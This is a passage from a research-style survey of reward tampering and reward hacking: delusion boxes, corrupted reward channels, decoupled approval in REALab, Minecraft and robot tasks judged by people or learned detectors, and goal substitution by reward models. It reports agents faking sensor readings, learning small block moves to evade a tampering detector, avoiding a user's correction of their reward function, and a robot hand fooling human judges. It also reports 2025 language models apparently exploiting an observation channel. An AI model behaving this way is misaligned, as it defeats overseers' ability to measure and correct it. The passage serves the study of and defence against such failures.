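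Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, count the cloth and the altered program as tampering, but not waiting for fog. They define tampering with the input to a reward function as changing how observations relate to the relevant features of the world, beyond the range the designer intended. Turning a camera is normally within that range, while taping a picture over the lens is not. A robot hand that only appears, from the camera's position, to hold an object is harder to classify. As an example of tampering with the reward function itself, they cite a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score.

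These categories depend on the designer's intentions. Everitt and colleagues note that tampering with a reward function can't be identified from states, actions and rewards alone, because someone must first specify which part of the world counts as the reward function. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) adds that altering the function is equivalent to altering its output at every step, provided the agent receives the same numbers. An agent that learns only from those numbers has no reason to distinguish the two, but the designer does, because a design that removes the incentive to alter the function can leave the incentive to alter the sensor.

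### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study an extreme case in which the agent completely controls its own inputs. They place a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. At each step the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a program, which turns the world's output into what the agent observes. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

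Ring and Orseau compare four idealised planning agents that differ in what they try to maximise. The agents consider every computable environment consistent with their experience, so no real computer could run them.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), since the agent might earn a perfect reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

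P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, it needs to be about 67 per cent sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It receives a utility of 1 the first time its observations satisfy a goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the agent can use a box that alters its observations, and the box has probability P of producing the four observations that would satisfy the goal. If achieving the goal in the world takes ten steps, using the box has an expected utility of P × 2⁻⁴, compared with 2⁻¹⁰ for achieving the goal. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/64. Removing the reward signal doesn't solve the problem if the agent still judges whether it has reached its goal from observations alone.

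The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce a simple sequence, which it can predict perfectly, and stops receiving information from the world. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it values observations it could not predict. It learns little from the output of its own program, and Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently.

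They call these conclusions "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an ideal version that already knows how its environment works. That agent also has no particular task, so it is little help to a designer who wants a plant watered.

Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can overwrite the agent's code. In one simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because the delusion box already guarantees it full reward and only a change to its code can end that.

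### Tomatoes that look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents versions of this problem in grid worlds small enough for ordinary agents. In each grid world, the agent observes a reward function but not the performance function, which measures what the designer wants.

In the tomato-watering world, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and they dry out again at random. The agent's reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered, but its performance depends on how many actually are. One square changes the agent's observation so that every tomato looks watered. An agent that stays there receives the highest reward while the tomatoes dry out.

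Leike and colleagues tested two standard reinforcement-learning agents on their grid worlds. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden measure wherever it differed from the reward. The researchers expected this because neither agent had a mechanism for handling the difference. They acknowledge that judging an agent by a function it never observes can seem unfair, but argue that real designers face the same situation and that some algorithms can find the right behaviour even from a flawed reward.

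In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran the same worlds as text with four language models from 2025. The prompts included the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but no objective. They estimate the maximum scores in the tomato world at about 55 for observed reward and 15 for true performance.

| Model | Observed reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|
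| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The model with the lowest observed reward kept the most tomatoes watered. Çağatan and Zhao describe the large gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The scores are weak evidence that the models intended to do this, since nobody had told them to water tomatoes. The equal scores in the last row also do not show that the model was trying to water the real plants. In another of the grid worlds, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well for not resisting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect.

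An agent can also fail in the tomato world without causing a false sensor reading. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes an agent that learned its reward function from comparisons between runs. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned function gave reward for entering any square with a tomato, whereas the true function gave reward only for watering one. The agent stayed on a single tomato square. It observed the tomatoes accurately, but its reward was misspecified, so a better sensor would not have helped.

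### When any reward might be false

If an agent knows that some of its rewards may be false, it might seem able to allow for this. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when that is possible. In their model, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C that determines what the agent observes there:

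R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot might suspect that reading, but if any kind of corruption is possible, it can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false.

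Their no-free-lunch theorem makes this precise. For every world, imagine a mirror world in which each true reward Ṙ(s) becomes 1 − Ṙ(s), while the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart and behaves identically in both. If it collects a true total of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get in the first world. The highest possible total in the mirror world is then t − m, so the agent's regrets are

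first world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of M − m. If totals can range from 0 to 10, every agent has a regret of at least 5 in one of the two worlds. In general, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst agent. The theorem assumes that every reward function and every form of corruption is possible, so a designer has to rule some out to get below this bound.

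Everitt and colleagues next assumed that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed rewards as evidence about true rewards. In some worlds that meet these assumptions, both agents still lose nearly all the true reward they could have earned. With ten states that might be corrupt, the long-run loss can reach 0.9 per step, where 1 is the most any agent can earn.

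The agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a faulty sensor reports a high reward in the shower, the agent cannot check that reading against observations from other states. *Decoupled* feedback lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another, for example from a supervisor's evaluation or from a story about what people value.

Suppose there are two rooms, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts the information the agent receives there. Under ordinary feedback, the agent observes 0 in room A and 1 in room B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0 if room B is corrupt, or both be 1 if room A is. Under decoupled feedback, the agent can receive information about both rooms' rewards while in either one. If it receives 0 for A and 1 for B in both rooms, those values must be correct, because at least one room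 is not corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, when at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, five states are enough, because the agent will observe the true reward from at least three of them. This works for faults that depend on where the agent is, but not for a supervisor who holds the same mistaken opinion everywhere, because the agent would then observe the same error from every state.

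They also suggest a less demanding approach, in which the agent picks at random among many states with high observed reward instead of always choosing the highest. If 5 out of 100 such states are corrupt, the agent picks a corrupt one only 5 per cent of the time. This helps only if genuine high-reward states greatly outnumber false ones.

### Judging the outcome instead of the signal

Another approach is to change what the agent maximises. A reinforcement-learning agent that plans ahead compares futures by the reward it expects in each. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that instead applies its own utility function to its whole history of observations and actions. Such an *observation-utility* agent can prefer a future in which it waters the plant to one in which it rewires the reward line, even if rewiring would bring more reward.

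Designers often don't know the right utility function, so Dewey also described an agent that learns it. The agent assigns probabilities to many utility functions U and revises them as its history h grows. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains that this agent scores each possible future with the utility functions that its evidence would support if that future came about. In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximises

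Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

where the first sum is over histories and the second over utility functions. This leaves a loophole if the agent can influence the evidence. Suppose a robot's learning rule trusts any written note. The robot could write itself a note that its owner wants the plant left dry, and then get full utility for doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues (2021) discuss learning processes that avoid this because their expected result does not depend on what the agent does. Even then, the agent may pursue information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating its user.

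In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard tried to keep agents from choosing to deceive themselves by defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its history of observations and actions. The agent infers the model from that history, then evaluates the state of the world that the model describes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares self-deception to watching a film, which changes a person's model of a make-believe world but not of the real one. An agent with this kind of utility function might experiment with a delusion box to learn how it works, but it would not count the box's pictures as watered plants.

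*Current-reward-function* agents address changes to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. If R_t is the reward function in place at time t, a standard agent planning at time k maximises the first sum below, and a current-reward-function agent the second:

standard: Σ R_t(s_t)

current: Σ R_k(s_t)

The only change is from R_t to R_k. The agent predicts future states and evaluates them all with its current reward function. It has no incentive to adopt a future function that gives maximum reward for everything, because it doesn't use that function to compare its options.

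The agent may still have an incentive to stop its user from correcting the reward function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world where the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past, and the agent can change the function itself by visiting two other squares. A standard agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A current-reward-function agent that predicts how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user but does not use those two squares. If it instead plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, it neither avoids the user nor changes the function.

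An agent that ignores future changes to its function is easier to correct, but it does not protect the function from accidents and may get into a position where it can't carry out a new objective. The results depend on further assumptions, including that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

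### A leak and its alarm

Suppose a pipe is leaking, an alarm is ringing, and an agent has ten hours to do one job. Repairing the pipe takes four hours and also stops the alarm. Cutting the alarm's wire takes one hour and stops the alarm but not the leak. The reward program gives a reward of 1 for every hour the alarm is quiet, but the agent could instead spend two hours rewriting the program to give 10 an hour whether or not the alarm is ringing. The table shows the undiscounted total that each kind of agent would use to judge each job.

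| Agent and what it counts | Repair the pipe | Cut the wire | Rewrite the program | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent: reward received | 6 | 9 | 80 | Rewrite |
| Current-reward-function agent: quiet hours | 6 | 9 | 0 | Cut |
| Observation-utility agent: quiet hours | 6 | 9 | 0 | Cut |
| Observation-utility agent: quiet hours, but none after cutting the wire | 6 | 0 | 0 | Repair |
| Model-based agent: hours without a leak | 6 | 0 | 0 | Repair |

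The current-reward-function agent has no reason to rewrite the program, but it silences the alarm because its present reward function depends on the alarm. The observation-utility agent also silences the alarm unless its utility function penalises cutting the wire. That penalty would not stop the agent from wrapping the alarm in a blanket, and the penalty would be a mistake if the alarm were faulty and needed disconnecting.

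A complete list of penalties is possible in principle. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function based on the full history can reward only that policy. But a designer who could write that function could usually program the policy directly.

The model-based agent repairs the pipe because it counts hours without a leak. It would still need protection against changes to its utility function, so Everitt and colleagues recommend combining the designs. In their version, the current reward function takes as input the agent's *belief state*, an internal summary of what the agent has observed and done.

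### Finding the goal in a world model

The model-based agent in the table makes the right choice only because its model represents the leak and its utility function refers to that representation. If the model does not distinguish the leak from the ringing alarm, the agent will predict nine good hours from cutting the wire. The other designs have the same requirement. A current reward function needs predicted states in a form it can evaluate, and an observation-utility function has to recognise success in a record of observations and actions.

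Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would fail in simpler ways first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair answer for models that predict badly, but a model can predict well without anyone knowing which of its internal numbers represent the leak.

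Everitt and colleagues state that belief-based rewards remove the problem of sensor tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets, and the original problem recurs inside the agent. The maze-solving network gives some idea of how difficult correct interpretation is, since Mini and colleagues could not find every way in which it tracked the cheese.

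The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. A model trained to predict observations doesn't need to represent the leak if a repaired pipe and a cut wire will always look the same to the agent. Representing the leak does help prediction if the agent may later see a wet floor or a water bill. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function can encourage the agent to look by giving reward only once the agent's history makes clear that the task is done.

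The analysis concerns the objective the designer gives the agent. It does not show that training will produce an agent that pursues that objective.

### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Decoupled approval avoids the need to find the goal inside the agent's model, by relying on a supervisor's judgement of individual actions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. The supervisor's approval covers the long-term consequences of k, so the agent can maximise it one step at a time instead of planning for future approval. The training update resembles REINFORCE, but uses the action the agent asked about:

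θ ← θ + α · (approval received for k) · ∇ log π(k | s)

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. Working has a true approval of 1, while tampering has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the feedback at that step. The agent currently does each half the time.

| Average feedback | About working | About tampering |
|---|---|---|
| On the action the agent takes | 1 | 10 |
| On a separately drawn action | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

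Training favours tampering when feedback concerns the action taken. If the two draws are independent, tampering inflates the feedback about both actions equally, by 5 on average, so working keeps its advantage of 1 and training favours it.

The general proof works the same way. If tampering adds an amount c that doesn't depend on the question, its average effect on the update is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. Tampering therefore doesn't change the expected update.

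Methods that store a running estimate for each action need an extra correction. As the policy changes during training, the agent requests feedback on tampering more often in the periods when it also tampers more often, so the feedback on tampering is still inflated. The correction gives more weight to feedback on actions that the agent seldom requests feedback about. In 98 of 100 runs of the working-and-tampering example, the corrected method favoured working over tampering on more than 80 per cent of steps. The uncorrected method did so in 15 runs, and the method that uses feedback on the action taken did so in none.

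Uesato and colleagues tested larger agents in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where the feedback is a physical object. Kumar and colleagues describe how a pair of blocks stores a number as the distance between them, which the feedback program sets and the agent reads. Pushing one block corrupts the next reading, while pushing the other corrupts all later ones. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode.

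The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number the program supplied.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
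| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, adjust the policy directly, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action. The last row gives a baseline for accidental contact with the blocks, and decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that baseline. Kumar and colleagues caution that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from accidental damage, and they recommend comparing both corruption and task performance with such a baseline.

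The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them away, ignoring the apples. An agent trained on approval of its own actions mostly gathered apples, but moved a block when it happened to pass one. Most of the improvement over standard training therefore came from using approval one step at a time, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Step-by-step approval may help less when a single action can start a long plan, as when an agent gives instructions to another program.

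The researchers trained the detector on examples of tampering, and it caught every tampering episode by a standard agent it had not seen before. When they used it to penalise an agent during training, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. A detector that works on existing agents can therefore fail once training rewards agents for evading it.

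Decoupled approval assumes that tampering affects all feedback equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. For example, an assistant might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is helpful, which would raise approval for persuasion in particular. They suspect the method can still work if the agent rarely tries such actions, but they have not proved it.

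The experiments also had an unusually good supervisor, a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to predict the results of actions the agent never took.

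## Games and robot tasks judged by people or learned detectors

People usually find it easier to judge a result they have watched than to predict the result of an action. For some tasks, human judgement is also the only way to detect success, because nobody knows how to write a program that recognises it. But training can require more judgements than people have time to give, so researchers train networks to judge in their place.

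### Caves and houses in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore and rebuild a landscape made of blocks. A program can easily check whether a player has made a diamond shovel, because the shovel appears in the player's inventory. Finding a cave is harder to check. A program that looks for a player standing in the dark with stone overhead would also accept a player who digs a hole and covers it. Building a house is even harder to check, because a program that counts walls, doors and roof blocks could accept a box made from the neighbours' walls.

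Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) deliberately chose tasks of this kind in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. Entrants had to build agents that could find a natural cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen a pair of animals beside a village house, and build a house in the village's style without damaging anything. Each task came with a short written description and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function.

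*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the instructions for the second competition, which illustrate what a program would have to check. Agents were not allowed to dig down from the surface to find a cave. Harming the village included attacking villagers and taking animals from existing pens. The organisers preferred houses that differed slightly from their neighbours but kept the same style.

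The agent also had to declare that it had finished, by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the Escape key in 2022. In the waterfall task, the agent's view at that moment counted as its photograph. An agent can press Escape anywhere, so the key press is a proxy for success. In the recordings, the key press and success nearly always occur together. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from the competition, counts a recording as a success if the player ended it deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, which gives a success rate of 95 per cent. This criterion is reasonable for experienced players, but an agent that imitates them can learn to press the key without finding the cave.

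*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes different ways that entrants dealt with this. One team's agent tended to stop too early, so the team let it end an episode only when it was confident enough in that action. The winning team wrote a rule that threw the snowball when an image classifier was confident that the agent was inside a cave, so the agent's declaration was only as reliable as the classifier.

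Human judges watched agents from two entries attempt the same task in the same world, then chose the better one or called a draw. The TrueSkill rating system turned these judgments into scores. In 2022, the organisers collected 3,049 usable comparisons from 65 online workers, who had to justify each choice in writing. They discarded another 417 low-quality answers.

| Player in 2022 | Average score over the four tasks |
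|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| Winning team | 0.73 |
| Second-placed team | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation agent | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

The human players scored far higher than every agent. The winning entry relied partly on hand-written scripts, for example to build the walls of a house. The scores are only relative, so we can't tell from them how often an agent found a cave. Judges called a draw in 28 per cent of the cave comparisons and 44 per cent of the animal pen comparisons.

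Some entries reached situations that accompany the task without completing it. The organisers' first imitation agent learned to go near waterfalls but usually did not make one. Shah, Wild and colleagues suggest that this happened because pouring water made up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions. This was a failure of imitation, since no reward was involved.

Another team in 2021 trained a reward model with the method of Ibarz and colleagues, whose own agent had ended up at the top of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge when its reward model was frozen. The team had no time to collect human judgements, so it used a program to label the clips. The program ranked human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with more than 80 per cent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did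 not visibly improve the agent. The labels depended on who was playing and when, so a model could predict them without being able to recognise a cave.

Programmed checks can still be useful for measuring progress. *BEDD* uses movement key presses as a rough measure of distance travelled and right mouse clicks as a measure of blocks placed, but warns that an agent could easily exploit either one if trained on it. *MineExplorer* (2026) compared programmed milestones in Minecraft with people's ratings of the model Claude Opus 4.6's performance. The ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5 when the program detected every milestone and below 3 when it detected none. This supports using milestones to evaluate a finished agent, but the comparison did not test training an agent to reach them.

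### A hand in front of the camera

Human judges can make mistakes that training then exploits. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between short clips. OpenAI's 2017 blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

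Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The judges saw a flat picture and could not tell how far away the hand was. If a ball is two metres from the camera, a hand hovering in front of it, 1.5 metres from the camera, covers the ball much as a grasping hand would. The hand looks a third larger than it would at the ball, but a judge who doesn't know how large it should look may not notice.

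The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. Collecting more judgements of the original view would probably have repeated the mistake, because people could not see the failure from that view. Continued feedback had worked for Ibarz and colleagues when people could see that an agent was loitering.

The evaluators preferred clips in which the hand covered the object, and training strengthened the movements that produced those clips. OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, though the robot could learn them without any model of the evaluators.

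### Training a success detector

A robot that learns from camera images may pass through tens of thousands of states in a few hours, far more than a person can label. A common alternative is to train a classifier, a network that sorts pictures into successes and failures. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, explain how a robot can exploit one. The simplest version works as follows:

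1. A person supplies pictures of the finished task, such as a mug on a coaster.
2. The robot moves at random, and a program stores pictures of the results as failures.
3. The classifier learns to tell the two sets apart and gives any new picture a probability p of showing success.
4. The robot trains with log p as its reward.
5. The policy reaches states unlike those in either set. The classifier wrongly accepts some of them, and training strengthens the behaviour that led there.

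The method of Fu and colleagues, called VICE, keeps updating the classifier. After each round of practice, it adds the states the policy has just visited to the failures, then trains the classifier again. Some of these states may be real successes, so it might seem that the classifier would learn to reject those too. But with equal numbers of pictures from the person and the policy, the best possible classifier gives a state s the probability

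D(s) = e(s) / (e(s) + v(s))

where e(s) is how common the state is among the person's examples and v(s) how common it is among the policy's visits. Suppose every example shows a mug on a coaster. The policy has found that the classifier also accepts a mug lying on its side, and now produces that result 60 per cent of the time and a mug on the coaster 10 per cent of the time. After retraining, the fallen mug gets a probability of 0, because no example shows it, and the mug on the coaster gets 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. If the policy later succeeds every time, that probability falls to 0.5, which is still higher than for any failure.

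The full method also accounts for how likely the policy was to take each action. Fu and colleagues tested it in simulation and measured how far the robot, or the object it was pushing, ended up from its goal. The table gives averages over five runs for the version whose objective is success at every step.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Updated classifier | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
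| Walk on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started three metres from its goal, so it made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. In the last two tasks, the updated classifier did better than the true signal, which gave a reward only inside the goal region. The updated classifier's probability rose gradually as the robot approached the goal, which made learning easier.

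These experiments used between 500 and 10,000 pictures of success. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced this to 80 by also having a person label pictures while a real robot trained. At regular intervals, the person was shown the picture that the classifier had rated most likely to be a success since the last query, and said whether it was one. Querying the pictures the classifier was least certain about worked less well. The aim was to remove false acceptances, which occur among the highly rated pictures.

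| Task | Fixed classifier | Policy's states added as failures | Questions to a person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure is a success rate over only ten trials, but the fixed classifier failed at every task. The robot asked 25 to 75 questions per task. In the draping task, Singh and colleagues also tried rewarding the robot for moving its gripper to the correct final position. The gripper reached that position, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box.

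Neither remedy would have exposed the hand in front of the camera. If a failure looks the same as a success, a person judging from the picture will accept it, and adding that picture to the classifier's examples of failure will also make it less confident about real successes.

### When false acceptances outnumber successes

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the attempts it accepts. Suppose it accepts every real success and 1 per cent of failures, and that an untrained robot succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts there are 100 successes and 99,900 failures, of which the detector accepts 999. Only 100 of the 1,099 accepted attempts, or about 9 per cent, are real. If p is the true success rate and f the false-acceptance rate, then

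share of accepted attempts that are real = p / (p + f(1 − p))

If 1 per cent of failed attempts are wrongly accepted as successes, the robot must succeed about 1 per cent of the time before real successes make up half of the accepted attempts.

The effect on training depends on which failures the detector accepts. If its errors are random, every kind of failure earns a reward on 1 per cent of attempts and success earns one every time, so training can still favour success. If instead all the false acceptances come from one behaviour, such as holding the hand in front of the camera, that behaviour earns a reward every time, as success does, and is ten times as common. A robot that imitates its accepted attempts in proportion to their frequency will then block the camera 91 per cent of the time and grasp the object 9 per cent of the time. The detector will accept all of these attempts, so further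 rounds of training won't change the proportions. The same detector now accepts 100 per cent of failures, up from 1 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to evaluation. *OSCAR* (2026) used a model to judge videos of robots and checked it against human labels on 100 clips, half of them successes. The model agreed with the label on 78. It accepted 66 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, so it would report a success rate of 38 per cent for these clips instead of 50. *OSCAR* concludes that the model under-reports success, but at these error rates that is true only if the true success rate is above about 23 per cent. For a robot that succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the model would report nearly 11 per cent.

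### Image-and-language models as judges

A model that handles both pictures and text can, in principle, judge any task someone can describe, whereas a classifier trained on pictures of mugs can judge only one. *SIMA 2* (2025) uses Google's Gemini in this way to train an agent in three-dimensional game worlds. Gemini proposes tasks that the agent could probably do from its current position, then scores its attempts, and the agent trains on the scored experience.

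False acceptances are particularly damaging in this kind of training because they reward the wrong behaviour, while false rejections only waste a success. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) compared simulated judges that made one error or the other, and found that false acceptances lowered the agent's final score more. *VLAW* (2026) found that its judge accepted too many failed attempts when asked for a simple yes or no, so it counted an attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false acceptances. A stricter threshold can also reject more real successes, but this is often worthwhile when successes are rare.

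*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models by asking each to rate robots' progress on a scale of 1 to 5 in 2,831 recordings. No model was good at every kind of task. Most robot recordings show successes, which makes it harder to train better judges, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by changing the instruction paired with a video or cutting the video short. Two models trained on this data ranked first and fourth of the 22. A real robot learned better with rewards from the larger of these two models than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with human rewards.

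Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models produced better policies in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. They conclude that a judge's accuracy on stored recordings is a good guide to how well it will work in training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *CriticHack*. They asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and counted how often it opened the upper one instead. One of the judges they used was *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which had learned from more than a million recordings, including many failures and videos paired with the wrong instruction.

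Before this training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points.

| Source of reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three appeared to work when judged by success rate alone. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent of trials to 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0 per cent after training on task completion.

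Robometer's overall accuracy also hid the problem. It scored a random success higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but when the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance. Most failures achieved very little, and Robometer recognised those easily. Its published training method also ends an episode once Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer runs, 89 per cent of the wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with only 73 per cent of the successes.

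Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes became more common. When training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy, the best policy multiplies each run's original frequency by e^(r/β), where r is the run's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table below applies this to the drawer task with an illustrative β of 0.5 and gives every run the average score for its outcome.

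| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3% |

The wrong-drawer outcome becomes more common even though it scores slightly lower than the correct one, because both score well above the overall average of 0.32. If a strong penalty keeps the change in the policy small, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average.

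Researchers can test before training whether goal substitution is likely. They let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and check whether the judge scores wrong-object failures above the attempts those failures could replace. Luo and colleagues applied the test in nine studies, and it predicted the outcome correctly in all of them. They made seven of those predictions before training. In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The test predicted goal substitution in one of three arrangements, where the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20 to 69 per cent. In the other two arrangements, that share fell to zero.

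One repair needs no human labels. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place and redraws the pictures, and Robometer scores the new ones. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new pictures show it closed, so the attempt earns little reward. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Giving no reward whenever another object moved did not work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The repair requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, and it would not catch a robot that handled the correct object in the wrong way.

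Lee and colleagues may still be right that accurate judges lead to higher success rates. Success rose with both learned judges in the drawer task. But a success rate does not show whether a robot failed by doing nothing or because it had learned to open the wrong drawer.

### Targets that cannot occur

A planning agent can also pursue a state it cannot reach. Some agents plan by choosing a target state generated by a network and trying to reach it. The network may combine familiar features into something impossible, such as a robot standing inside a wall. It may also generate a state that the agent can no longer reach, such as a full can after the only tap has run dry.

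*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) argues that generators cannot, in general, avoid producing hallucinated targets. It proposes a second network that estimates whether each target is feasible, so that the agent can reject infeasible targets before acting on them. If the estimates are right, a bad target wastes only the computation used to generate and reject it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents without such a check accept every proposed target.

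Suppose an impossible target appears to be worth 10, while a real one is worth 3 and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of reaching it. An agent that compares only the values will pursue the impossible target. If the second network correctly gives that target a 0 per cent chance of being reached, the agent compares expected values of 0 and 2.7 and chooses the real one. But if the network gives the impossible target even a 30 per cent chance, that target's expected value is 3 and the agent pursues it again.

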